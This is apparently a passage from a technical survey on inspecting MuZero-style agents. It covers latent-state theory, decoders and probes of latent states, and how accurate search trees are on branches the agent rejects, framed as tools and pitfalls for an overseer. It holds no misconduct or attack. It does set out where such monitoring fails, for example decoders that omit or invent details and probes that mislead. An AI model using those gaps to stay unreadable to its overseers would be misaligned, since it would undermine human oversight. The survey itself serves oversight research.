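The MuZero-style method first takes random actions and records what happens. It then learns a latent state by predicting the total cost over the next several steps from recent sensor readings and actions. It learns the dynamics by predicting the same kind of total starting one step later, and it never predicts the sensor readings themselves.

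Tian and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this latent state comes close to the estimate from a Kalman filter, the standard method for inferring a hidden state from noisy readings. The resulting controller is nearly optimal, and its shortfall from optimal performance shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, where *T* is the length of the recording.

The method recovers the estimate only up to a change of coordinates. If the true state is a position and a velocity, each latent number may be a mix of the two. Because this mixing is linear, an overseer could undo it with a modest number of examples where the true state is known.

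The theorem depends on a condition that Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call "cost observability" in Part I of the same work. Every part of the state must eventually affect the cost. Suppose a cart has position *p* and velocity *q*, which change to 0.9*p* + *q* and 0.9*q* at each step, and the cost of a state is *p*². Without noise or actions, the total cost over two steps is

$$p^2+(0.9p+q)^2=1.81p^2+1.8pq+q^2$$

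The velocity affects the second cost but not the first, so a model that predicts the total has to track both numbers. Tian and colleagues see this as a reason to predict costs over several steps, as MuZero does.

If a third number recorded the condition of a vase that affects neither the cart nor the cost, it wouldn't appear in the total, so even a perfect prediction of the total would reveal nothing about it. The result shows that the model will track everything that affects the cost, but the theorem's condition rules out cases like the vase, which are the kind that worry an overseer.

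Even for the parts of the state that affect the cost, the proof covers a much simpler learner than MuZero. Tian and colleagues use random actions instead of planned ones and do not predict a policy. They also split learning into separate regressions that they can solve exactly, whereas MuZero trains all its networks together. They leave nonlinear systems as an open question, so the proof does not cover board games, Atari or most robots with cameras.

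The guarantee also weakens quickly as problems grow. The bound on excess cost contains the 23rd power of the number of state variables, so doubling that number multiplies the bound by more than eight million. Real performance may be far better than the theorem guarantees.

The analysis also revealed a possible problem for anyone decoding a tree. The cost depends on the length of the latent vector, which rotation does not change, so the representation and the dynamics can end up in differently rotated coordinates. Tian and colleagues had to add a step to align them. They say MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead. If some misalignment remained, a decoder fitted to root states would decode the imagined states below them incorrectly.

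A broader theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts goals made up of as many as *n* subgoals in sequence. It achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that anyone can calculate the world's transition probabilities from this agent's choices, with an error of at most

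$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where *P* is the true probability. The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Its choice indicates which goal is easier to achieve, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, an agent with *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1 gives an error of at most about 0.11.

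A courier would need to know what breaks vases to reliably follow instructions such as "deliver the parcel and leave the vase intact". MuZero learns each game with one fixed reward, so the theorem does not apply to it. Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem does not hold for agents that are only good at single-step goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to less general agents and to worlds that the agent can't fully observe.

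Even for a general agent, the theorem shows that the information is in the policy as a whole. An overseer could extract it by giving the agent many goals, but might still be unable to read it from a particular node. The proof by Richens and colleagues also assumes that the agent can get from any state of the world to any other, which is false if the agent can break a vase that no one can mend.

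## Turning latent states back into pictures of the game

Researchers have to examine trained MuZero networks to find out what the latent states encode, because the loss function shows only what they can omit. Researchers have plotted these states as points in space and trained decoders to reconstruct the board or screen from them. In small board games, the decoded images are accurate for several imagined moves but become blurry after the search plays an illegal move. In Atari games, the images often lack the ball or the ghosts that determine the score.

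### Two paths for the same drive

In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained MuZero on two control tasks small enough to plot. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to reach the top of the right-hand hill. The car's true state is two numbers, its position and velocity.

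The researchers plotted latent states for MountainCar that had four numbers each. MuZero rescales each latent state so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1, which leaves two of the four free to vary. The researchers reduced the four dimensions to three with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most. In a blog post on the project, de Vries and Voskuil report that these three directions account for about 90% of the variation.

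When the researchers encoded every combination of position and velocity, the plot showed a bent and stretched copy of the original grid. The network had therefore kept most of the car's state, although the loss had no term for this. It also placed similar states far apart when they had different prospects. For example, a car with just enough speed to reach the top is next to a slightly slower one on the grid, but the slower car will roll back and have to start again.

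The researchers then plotted one successful drive as two paths through latent space. For the first path, they encoded every observation. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics network to predict the later latent states from the same actions. The paths diverged, and the predicted one left the region that the encoded observations occupied. De Vries and colleagues saw this repeatedly across experiments. According to the blog post, the values along the two paths were still similar.

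*Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Internal State Representations through Self-Supervision* (Scholz, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example of what MuZero's loss allows. Encoded states could use only the first half of the vector and imagined states only the second half. A decoder fitted to encoded states would then fail at every node below the root, even if the imagined states contained the same information.

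An imagined path can support good decisions even where it departs from the encoded one. De Vries and colleagues tested this by "blindfolding" the MountainCar agents, giving them real observations only at set intervals and having them rely on imagined states in between. All the agents still solved the task with ten steps between observations, although training had unrolled the model for only three steps. One version solved it with 200 steps between observations, the length of a whole episode. Each result comes from a single run.

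### Losses that pull the paths together

The version that managed 200 steps had an extra term in its training loss. De Vries and colleagues tried two such terms:

$$\ell_{\text{contrastive}}=\sum_k\big\lVert \varphi(o_{t+k})-\hat s_k\big\rVert^2,\qquad \ell_{\text{decoding}}=\sum_k\big\lVert o_{t+k}-d(\hat s_k)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $o_{t+k}$ is the observation *k* steps after time *t*, φ is the representation network, $\hat s_k$ is the latent state after *k* imagined steps, and *d* is a decoder. Over several imagined steps, the contrastive term applies the penalty that Voelcker and colleagues describe. The researchers treated the encoding of each real observation as a fixed target, because otherwise the networks could reduce the loss to zero by giving every situation the same latent state. The decoding term penalizes errors in the observation that the decoder reconstructs from the imagined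 state.

Both terms kept the two MountainCar paths closer together, especially the contrastive term. They also sped up learning on MountainCar, where the agent gets little reward to learn from, though plain MuZero eventually played just as well. Neither term helped on CartPole, where plain MuZero succeeded in about 75% of runs.

Scholz and colleagues tested similar terms on CartPole and on LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. In CartPole, the average score rose from 281 to 376 with the decoding term, to 296 with the term that matches latent states, and to 411 with both. In LunarLander, it rose from −35 to 43 with the decoding term, to 32 with the matching term, and to 100 with both. Scores varied widely between runs, and the researchers did not measure whether the latent states had become more consistent.

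The best-known use of a consistency term is EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns Atari games from about two hours of play. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, used the loss

$$\ell_{\text{consistency}}=-\cos\big(P_1(s),\,P_2(P_1(\hat s))\big)$$

where *s* is the encoding of the real observation, $\hat s$ is the imagined state, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are small extra networks. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The loss compares the outputs of the extra networks, so the latent states can still differ in ways that $P_1$ ignores.

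EfficientZero's average score across 26 games was 194% of a human tester's with this term and 88% without it. Removing the term lowered the score in 21 of the games. Guei, Ju and colleagues, whose decoder is described next, note that several later systems adopted such terms as a known improvement.

To find out why the consistency term mattered, Ye and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a decoder to the latent states. The decoder redrew the current screen well for both versions of the agent. For the next five screens, it could redraw the basic picture only for the version with the term. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure without the term to a shift between encoded and imagined states, the same divergence that de Vries and colleagues plotted.

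The pictures may have failed because the imagined states lost the information, or because they kept it in a format the decoder couldn't read. The agent without the term played most of the games badly after its two hours of practice, so its model may have been poor. A fully trained MuZero might give better pictures.

### A decoder trained with the agent

The most detailed study of decoded MuZero states is by Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained MuZero together with a decoder on Go with a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku (where the first player to place five stones in a row wins) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The total loss was

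$$L=L_{\text{MuZero}}+\lambda_d L_{\text{decoder}}+\lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}}$$

Training for board games used a $\lambda_d$ of 1 and no consistency term. Training for Atari games used a $\lambda_d$ of 25 and a $\lambda_c$ of 1, because the pictures are harder to learn. The decoder had to redraw the stones from each of the last eight turns in Go, and one colour image of 96 by 96 pixels in Atari.

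They first checked whether the decoder affected play:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9 × 9 | 1,089 Elo | 1,000 Elo |
| Gomoku | 1,049 Elo | 1,000 Elo |
| Breakout | 359 points | 383 points |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,529 points | 3,733 points |
| Pong | 19.7 points | 20.1 points |

The Elo figures come from 200 games between the two versions. The decoder version's 89-point lead corresponds to scoring about 62%, but it may be an accident of one training run. Guei and colleagues also trained Go programs with other weights on the two added losses, and the eight combinations ranged from 919 to 1,131 Elo without a clear trend. In Atari, the version without a decoder kept the consistency term, so the table does not compare the decoder with the original MuZero.

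An earlier experiment had a similar result. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) added a reconstruction loss to MuZero in five environments, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated humanoid robot. Final performance hardly changed, but the agents started improving sooner in every environment except the humanoid. An overseer who wants pictures of an agent's plans may therefore be able to get them without weakening the agent.

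### Pictures after up to 20 imagined steps

Guei and colleagues decoded latent states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 imagined steps and compared the pictures with what the agent really saw at those moments.

In Go, the reconstructed board was accurate at the start and stayed clear for a few steps, but had blurred by step 20. Gomoku was similar, except that a few faint stones appeared in the wrong places even when the network encoded the real board. Guei and colleagues suggest that Gomoku's larger board, 15 by 15, is harder to learn.

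The reconstructed Atari pictures had missing or unclear details even before the model predicted any future steps. The ball was missing in Breakout, the moving figures were unclear in Ms. Pac-Man, and the ball was a smudge in Pong. Errors increased as the model predicted more steps, mostly in small or moving objects, and the score display also tended to blur.

The researchers also unrolled the model over whole games from the first move and plotted the decoded pictures as paths, much as de Vries and colleagues had plotted latent states. In the board games, the predicted paths followed the real ones closely. In Atari, only pictures from five-step unrolls stayed close, and five steps was also the unroll length used in training.

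The decoder also did worse on positions from the start of training, when the agent still played almost at random, than on the more familiar positions from recent games. It drew blurry stones on empty points, and in Atari games it left out bricks, ghosts and the Pong ball.

These were small programs. Their networks had two or three blocks of layers, compared with 16 in the original MuZero's dynamics network, and they ran 16 to 18 simulations per move during training. Larger networks might keep clearer pictures for longer, or encode the same facts in ways that are harder to decode.

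### A Gomoku tree with a picture at every node

Guei and colleagues then decoded part of a Gomoku search tree. Their diagram shows the root and nine other nodes, labelled A to I. Each node has two boards, one with the position that the moves would really produce and one with the position decoded from the latent state.

At the root and at nodes A, B, D and E, every move is legal and the two boards match. The pictures at the other five nodes are blurry. Node C follows an illegal move, a stone placed on an occupied point. MuZero's search can include such a move because it checks legality only at the root. Nodes F, G, H and I come after the game has ended. At F, White completes a row of five after Black has already won.

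White's late row does not change the predicted result. The value for Black is higher at G, H and I than at the legal node E, and highest at I, the deepest of the three. To see how long this lasts, Guei and colleagues unrolled 500 recent games from start to finish and continued each for another 100 imaginary moves. The value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

This fits the original MuZero's training, which teaches the network to keep predicting the final result after a game ends. Ten moves is twice as far as the model unrolls in training, so the behaviour extends somewhat beyond what the network was trained on.

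Such nodes become more common near the end of a game and in larger searches, because the search runs out of legal continuations to add. An overseer who counts wins in a Gomoku tree should therefore check whether some of them are repeats of a game that is already over. The overseer can do this using the rules of Gomoku, without a decoder. In a task without written rules, the blur might be the only visible sign of these nodes.

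### What the decoder adds to the picture

If a decoded picture correctly shows a detail that varies from case to case, and the decoder couldn't have produced that detail by chance or from its training alone, then the latent state must contain information about it. The walls of the Breakout screen don't meet this test, because a decoder can learn them once and draw them every time, whatever the latent state contains.

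The decoder can also add details that usually occurred together in its training data. Suppose the courier robot from the earlier example always breaks the vase when it goes through the hall. A decoder trained on those trips could draw a broken vase whenever the latent state indicates the hall, even if the state contains nothing about the vase. To rule this out, an overseer needs trips where someone removed the vase beforehand. If the decoder still draws fragments, it is adding them because the robot is in the hall.

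An object can also be missing from the decoded picture even when the latent state contains information about it. The Breakout ball covers only a few of the 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out adds almost nothing to the decoder's loss. The agent's networks choose moves from latent states alone, yet it averaged 359 points. It could hardly have hit the ball so often if those states gave no indication of where it was. An overseer who concluded from the picture that the agent had lost track of the ball would be wrong.

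A probe is a better tool for recovering a single fact, like the ball's position. It is a small model fitted to predict that fact from a frozen network's latent states. Researchers usually score probes by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS, a model that learns Breakout by predicting future screens. A linear probe recovered the ball's horizontal position with an *R*² of 0.85 and the paddle's with more than 0.99. These scores don't carry over to MuZero because, unlike IRIS, it doesn't have to predict the screen.

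### Training together or fitting afterwards

A decoder trained with the agent can change the latent states it is meant to reveal. Training on its errors adjusts the representation and dynamics networks as well as the decoder. Scholz and colleagues point out that this pushes those networks to keep whatever helps redraw the observation. For example, the latent state could encode a vase that plain MuZero would have ignored, only because doing so helps the decoder redraw it.

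The Breakout experiments by Guei and colleagues suggest that the clarity of the decoded pictures depended heavily on the training setup and was a poor guide to how well the agent could play. The pictures were mostly incorrect with a decoder weight of 15 or less and much better with 25 or more. Adding the consistency term also made them markedly clearer. The agent's scores showed no matching trend and stayed between 331 and 384 points.

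Training a decoder jointly with MuZero alters the agent, and how much this matters depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know what MuZero represents when trained without a decoder can't rely on a jointly trained one. An overseer who wants to inspect one particular agent can train it with a decoder from the start, because the altered agent is the one that will act.

Fitting a decoder after the agent is trained leaves the agent unchanged, but a bad picture may then come from a poor decoder. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) fitted decoders to frozen latent states and plotted one test image at several stages of decoder training. The image became steadily more accurate, although the latent state never changed. An overseer who stopped training the decoder early would have underestimated what the state contained.

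A powerful probe can produce the opposite mistake, because it may score well by exploiting patterns in the data unrelated to the latent states. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) guards against this by training a control probe of the same design on shuffled targets. It reports each model's error as a percentage of the control's, so 100% means the latent states did not help.

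Haile (2026), in *SkyNet*, fitted linear probes to the 512-number latent states of a MuZero agent that plays Skyjo, a card game in which many cards lie face down. The probes recovered the number of face-down cards with an *R*² of 0.75 and the sum of the visible cards with an *R*² of 0.48. They predicted the total value of the face-down cards less accurately than guessing the average would.

Haile also trained a version with extra outputs that predict the winner and the final ranking. Probes on this version scored 0.08 for the player's own hidden cards and 0.17 for the opponent's. No player can see these cards, so even an ideal agent could only estimate them. The scores rose above zero only after the network had added information about whose perspective to take, so part of the gain may come from that information identifying whose cards the probe should count. Still, this version beat the standard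 agent in 75% of their games after 1,000 rounds of training.

### Information that the value estimate uses

Even if a probe reliably finds the vase in the courier robot's latent states, the value estimate may not depend on it. A latent state contains many numbers, and the ones that reveal the vase may have no effect on the value. Even training a decoder with the agent doesn't prevent this, because nothing in the joint loss requires the decoder and the prediction network to use the same numbers.

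*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) illustrates the difference between information that can be read from a latent state and information that is useful for planning. It compares four versions of a model that plans how to push a block into place. Probes recovered the task's state almost equally well from all four, with *R*² values within 0.03 of each other, but the versions' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

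To find out whether the value estimate uses a fact, an overseer can change that fact in the latent state and see whether the value changes. Suppose a linear probe predicts the fact as $w\cdot s+b$, where *s* is the latent state, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The smallest edit that makes the probe report a chosen number *y* is

$$s'=s+\frac{y-(w\cdot s+b)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

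The overseer then runs the prediction network on *s* and *s′* and compares the two values.

Suppose the robot's latent state is (0.6, 0.2). The first number measures progress towards the customer and the second records damage to the vase. The value is ten times the first number, or 6. A good probe for the damage has weights (0, 1). Setting its reading to 1 changes the state to (0.6, 1), but the value stays at 6 because it doesn't depend on the damage, even though the state records it.

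Now suppose the vase was usually broken in the probe's training examples when the robot was close to the customer. The probe might learn the weights (0.6, 0.8) instead. Setting its reading to 1 would change the state to about (0.89, 0.58) and raise the value to 8.9. This edit would also move the robot closer to the customer, so the overseer would wrongly conclude that the robot's value estimate depends on the vase.

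A convincing test therefore needs comparisons. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) says that an edit should change the targeted information without corrupting the rest of the state. It compares each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. It also requires the model to continue correctly from the edited state. If an edit moves the ball in Breakout, the next imagined states should show the ball travelling from its new position.

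Zhang tried a simpler version on IRIS, shifting its internal states along a probe's direction. Larger shifts changed its predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large enough shift in almost any direction would disturb the predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The difference between objects is more informative, as shifts along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as equal shifts along the ball's.

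De Vries, Guei and Haile did not edit individual facts in MuZero's latent states. Guei and colleagues have released their trained models and decoders, so others could try this. In Gomoku, one could take a node where Black has four stones in a row, edit the latent state until the decoder shows only three, and check whether Black's value falls. At the root, the overseer can more easily remove the stone from the real board and encode the board again.

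### Clear roots above wrong branches

Fitting a probe at the root and then using it throughout the tree can also mislead when the imagined states are wrong. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) describes a three-step test for this. The researcher first checks that a probe can read the relevant quantity from real encoded states, and then that it can detect the effect of an action after the environment has carried it out. The researcher compares the model's imagined effects with the real ones only after both checks.

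Vakalis applied the test to three copies of LeWorldModel, which learns by predicting video, on a simulated running robot called Cheetah. The probe recovered the robot's speed from real states with an *R*² of about 0.6. For the effects of actions imagined five steps ahead, the *R*² was between −3.4 and −6.3, far worse than predicting that the actions had no effect. The latent states as a whole had moved in roughly the right direction, so a general measure of similarity would have missed the problem. Five copies of another model, PreJEPA, had the same problem, but much milder.

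In a second experiment, Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on the same robot. Unlike LeWorldModel, TD-MPC2 learns from task rewards. The largest model's reward predictions were nearly the most accurate, but the physical quantities decoded from its imagined states were the least accurate, and it scored badly when it planned. An overseer who compared only predicted and actual rewards would have missed these problems.

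### Blur as a warning of unfamiliar states

The Gomoku tree suggests that blur in the decoded pictures could serve as a warning sign. For each point on the board, the decoder outputs a number that should be near 0 or 1, so a program could flag any node where many of the numbers lie in between. The poorer pictures from early-training positions support the idea, since those positions were unfamiliar too.

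But blur has other causes. When several pictures are possible, a decoder trained to minimize squared error does best by drawing their average. If a ball is equally likely to go left or right, that average shows a faint ball on each side, even when the situation is familiar. Small objects can also be faint or missing, for the same reason as the Breakout ball. In Ms. Pac-Man, an alarm based on blur would go off constantly.

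The sharpness of a decoded picture also doesn't show whether the value estimate is right. Nodes just past the end of a Gomoku game have blurry pictures but can still have accurate values. KataGo lost to an adversary even though it received the exact board as input, and a MuZero agent with the same weakness could predict a win while its latent state decoded to a picture with every stone of a doomed group in the right place.

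Guei and colleagues give one decoded tree as an illustration and do not report how often blurry nodes are illegal, or how many illegal nodes look sharp. Both rates would be easy to measure in Gomoku, where a program can check every node against the rules. There is reason for caution, because Vakalis tested a related warning sign, disagreement among several copies of a model, and found that it ranked errors well close to the training data but became less reliable further away, where an overseer would need it most.

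An overseer can also measure a decoder's accuracy while the agent is running by comparing the decoded pictures of future states with later real observations. The overseer can check the picture one step ahead after one move, and the picture five steps ahead after five moves, provided the agent followed that line. This method can't check pictures from branches the agent rejected.

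## How accurate the tree is away from the agent's usual behaviour

If researchers can reset the environment, they can test the branches an agent rejects by taking the actions it would have avoided. Such tests show that MuZero's learned model is most accurate for the actions the agent usually takes and becomes less accurate as a branch departs from them. Value estimates seem to have a similar weakness, even when the search uses the environment's exact rules.

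### Measuring the model's error

He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on CartPole, Breakout and a version of LunarLander without randomness. They saved each agent's networks at several stages of training.

| | CartPole | LunarLander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Longest horizon tested for the agent's own policy | 10 steps | 10 steps | 5 steps |
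| Length of the action sequences compared | 8 steps | 4 steps | 4 steps |

To measure the model's error on a sequence of *h* actions, they added up the discounted rewards that the actions really earn and subtracted the total that the model predicts:

$$\text{error}=\Big|\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}u_k-\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}r_k\Big|$$

Here *u* is an observed reward, *r* is a predicted one and γ is the discount. In CartPole, the agent earns a point for every step that the pole stays up. Suppose the agent pushes left three times and the pole falls before the agent earns the third point, but the model predicts all three. The error is then γ², or just under 1. The measure leaves out the value estimate *v*, so it tests only the learned model.

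The error for a whole policy was the difference between the average real total and the average predicted total over the sequences the policy might choose. Errors in opposite directions therefore cancel. If a policy chooses equally often between a sequence the model overrates by 2 points and one it underrates by 2, the policy's error is zero, but an overseer who reads either branch sees a prediction that is wrong by 2 points.

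Even for the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero only over short horizons and grew with each further step. No horizon was longer than the number of steps the model unrolled in training. Some growth is unavoidable, because a longer horizon includes more rewards that the model can mispredict. Still, the model was not fully value equivalent for the policy that had produced its training data.

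The researchers then took states from the agents' own play and tried every possible action sequence of the lengths in the table. In CartPole, where the agent can only push left or right, that makes 256 sequences per state. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences, perhaps partly because these cause abrupt events, such as a crash, which are hard to predict. The pattern seemed to become clearer with training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became more predictable. The search tree of a well-trained agent may therefore be especially uneven in its accuracy, with large errors for actions the agent rarely takes.

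He et al. also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In CartPole and LunarLander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards. An overseer therefore can't rely on the agent's current tree to show how good a strategy is if the agent hasn't learned it yet.

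### Search without the policy prior

A further experiment tested how much these errors affect planning. The researchers replaced the network's value estimates with random rollouts inside the model, so that the result would depend mainly on the model. They ran the search with either the learned model or the true one, and with either the agent's policy prior or a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability.

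A search with a uniform prior can fail even if the model is perfect. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chang, Henaff and colleagues give an example with ten actions per step, where only one sequence leads to a reward. A search that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right one when sequences are three steps long, but only about a one in ten million chance when they are ten steps long. The comparison with the true model controls for this, because both searches have the same number of possibilities to look through.

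With a uniform prior, planning with the learned model failed completely in LunarLander and Breakout, while planning with the true model did not. In CartPole, planning with the learned model was somewhat useful after enough training, but still much worse than planning with the true model.

The learned model did better when planning used the agent's own prior. Given enough simulations, planning with the learned model improved on the prior alone in CartPole and LunarLander, though by much less than planning with the true model did. In Breakout, it never improved on the prior alone.

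To find out why the prior helped, the researchers measured the model's errors along the lines that the search simulated in CartPole. The errors were smaller with the trained prior than with the uniform one, and the visits stayed closer to the prior. The trained prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search in the part of the tree where the model is more accurate. This gives an overseer some reason to trust heavily visited branches more than rarely visited ones, although visiting a branch does not make its predictions more accurate.

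### Predictions about rejected actions

An overseer often wants to know what would have happened if the agent had done something else. Suppose the courier robot goes through the hall, where it breaks the vase, and its tree predicts 10 points for that route but only 2 for crossing the porch. If the robot has rarely crossed the porch, the 2 is one of the least reliable numbers in the tree, so the overseer can't rely on it to conclude that the safer route would have earned 8 points less.

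The number is still an exact record of what the search computed, so it can help explain why the robot chose the hall, but it is poor evidence about the porch itself. The model's mistake about the porch can also last, because an agent that avoids the porch collects no data that would correct it.

An overseer's display could warn about such branches by multiplying the policy priors along each one. A branch whose three actions have priors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of about 0.65. A branch with priors of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.006, so the display could shade it as doubtful. He et al. ranked sequences by the agent's behaviour after search, but the display could use the prior instead, because it learns to imitate that behaviour and is already in the tree. The overseer would need to test some unlikely branches in a simulator to choose a sensible cut-off.

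This warning would miss a situation that is unfamiliar from the start, because the network returns a prior for any input and may give one action a probability of 0.9 even in a state unlike anything in its training data.

The results also come from small, fully observable environments, and He and colleagues caution against applying them to agents trained with extra loss terms, such as EfficientZero's consistency term, which may help a model generalize.

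### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

MuZero plays very well despite these errors. Guei and colleagues suggest this is because the search averages many simulations, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

To test this, they averaged the network's value estimates over runs of 1, 15 or 30 successive positions, once using latent states encoded from real observations and once using imagined states, and compared the averages. In Go and Gomoku, trees with 400 simulations have an average depth of 15 steps, and trees with more than 10,000 simulations have an average depth of 30.

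In Go, the error was much smaller for the longer runs than for single estimates, which suggests that overestimates and underestimates cancelled. Gomoku showed a similar pattern, and its errors levelled off at about 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no real difference, and the imagined values were consistently too high or consistently too low, though the error stayed within a limited range.

Guei and colleagues then connect this finding to the theory of tree search. They write the result of each simulation as the action's true value μ plus an error δ, so that the average over *n* simulations is

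$$\overline X=\mu+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

The search still settles on the best action in the long run, even if individual errors grow with depth, assuming that the average error shrinks to zero as the search adds more predictions.

Whether the average falls depends on how closely the errors are related. If each error has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

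$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If individual errors have a standard deviation of σ = 0.2, the average over 100 simulations is typically off by 0.02 when the errors are uncorrelated and by 0.14 when their correlation is 0.5. In the correlated case, running more simulations doesn't bring the typical error below 0.14.

Errors in the tree are likely to be correlated, because the same networks make every prediction in it. For this reason, *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) does not treat the results of different simulations as independent. The Pong results fit this view better than they fit the assumption that errors cancel.

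The evidence from Go and Gomoku also covers only moves that were played, because the comparison needs a real observation at every step. It doesn't test the branches an agent rejects. The comparison also treats the network's estimate from a real observation as correct, so a blind spot like KataGo's would not count as an error.

Shared errors do less harm when they affect every action equally. If the network overrates every root action by 0.1, the best one still ranks first. But the experiments on unlikely sequences suggest that errors differ between familiar and unfamiliar actions, which are the ones an overseer most wants to compare.

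Guei and colleagues also found that the model's errors were generally larger when they unrolled it through games from the start of training, which no longer resembled the agent's play, than through recent games. In Go and Gomoku, the errors were larger for the second player's moves, so an overseer may need to measure accuracy separately for each side.

### When larger searches help

If errors cancel, a larger search should improve play. Guei and colleagues tested one trained agent per game with different numbers of simulations, and compared each score with the agent's score with 400 simulations. The Go and Gomoku agents kept improving as the search grew. The Pong agent played almost perfectly at every search size. The Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man agents played worse once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors built up along the longer imagined sequences of moves.

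*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* reports a similar loss at a smaller budget. The researchers took MuZero agents trained for seven tasks with 10, 25 or 50 simulations per move and let them use up to 625. At 625, the median reward was 4.7 percentage points below the agents' usual level. Reward rose slightly in Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a double pendulum, and in Sokoban, but fell in Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man.

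An overseer might ask for a longer search to get a fuller record of the alternatives. The longer search examines more of them, but it also reaches deeper and less familiar states. In some tasks, the larger tree would lead to a worse decision than the smaller one.

### Value errors under exact rules

The same researchers separated the model's errors from those of the value estimate by replacing the learned model with the environment's own simulator. With 25, 125 or 625 simulations, this raised the median reward by only about two percentage points over the usual level. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. However, the simulator gave the search access to information that no player can see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

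They then replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one level of the tree before moving to the next. This search ignored the policy prior, passed the highest value it found back to the root instead of an average, and played the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even with the exact simulator. With the simulator, the value estimate was the main learned part still in use, so an inaccurate model could not be the cause.

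In Sokoban, the agent has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once. Choosing the action with the highest resulting value worked much worse than following the prior. The researchers infer that value estimates are more often badly wrong after actions the agent rarely takes.

That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't prove it, because choosing the highest of several estimates favours whichever is most inflated. Suppose the best action is worth 0.6, the other four are worth 0.5, and each estimate can be off by up to 0.2. One of the four may easily be estimated at 0.65 and be chosen, even though the errors are no larger for unusual actions. Under either explanation, an overseer shouldn't rank barely visited actions by their estimated values.

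A further experiment shows how the two kinds of error combine in new situations. The researchers trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on others. When the agents searched with the learned model, performance improved slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. When they used the simulator instead, performance began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. That it fell even with the simulator's exact rules points to errors in the value estimate and the policy prior.

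Chang and colleagues found a related problem in simulated robots. They compared two agents with similar networks, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. TD-MPC2 plans by sampling short action sequences and scoring them with a learned model and a value function. MR.Q also learns a model but normally acts without searching. Adding TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q lowered its score on 16 of 17 tasks. The same search improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of the 17, although the two models were about equally accurate.

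The difference lay largely in how far each agent overestimated its future rewards. When search was added to MR.Q, the search chose the actions used to collect data, but the value function was trained on actions from a separate policy network. Training therefore relied on value estimates for actions missing from the data, and those estimates tended to be too high. MuZero's value targets come from play that uses its search, so it need not have this mismatch. More generally, any search for the highest value risks finding the places where the value function overestimates.

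To correct this, Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and used the lowest of their estimates, both in training and when scoring imagined sequences. The resulting agent beat all the others they tested on three of four sets of tasks. With two value functions instead of ten, it scored lower on all four.

With several value functions, an overseer's display would show a range of estimates for each node instead of a single number. A node with estimates between 5.8 and 6.2 would look different from one with estimates between 1 and 9, even if both averaged 6. Agreement would not guarantee accuracy, because value functions trained on the same data can make the same errors.

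### Storing an uncertainty with each value

Oren and colleagues build a measure of doubt into the search itself. Their method, Epistemic MCTS, tracks epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data could reduce. Each new node gets an uncertainty for its predicted reward and another for its value estimate, in addition to the usual numbers. During backup, the program combines these variances along the path:

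$$\sigma_k^2=\sigma_{R,k}^2+\gamma^2\sigma_{k+1}^2$$

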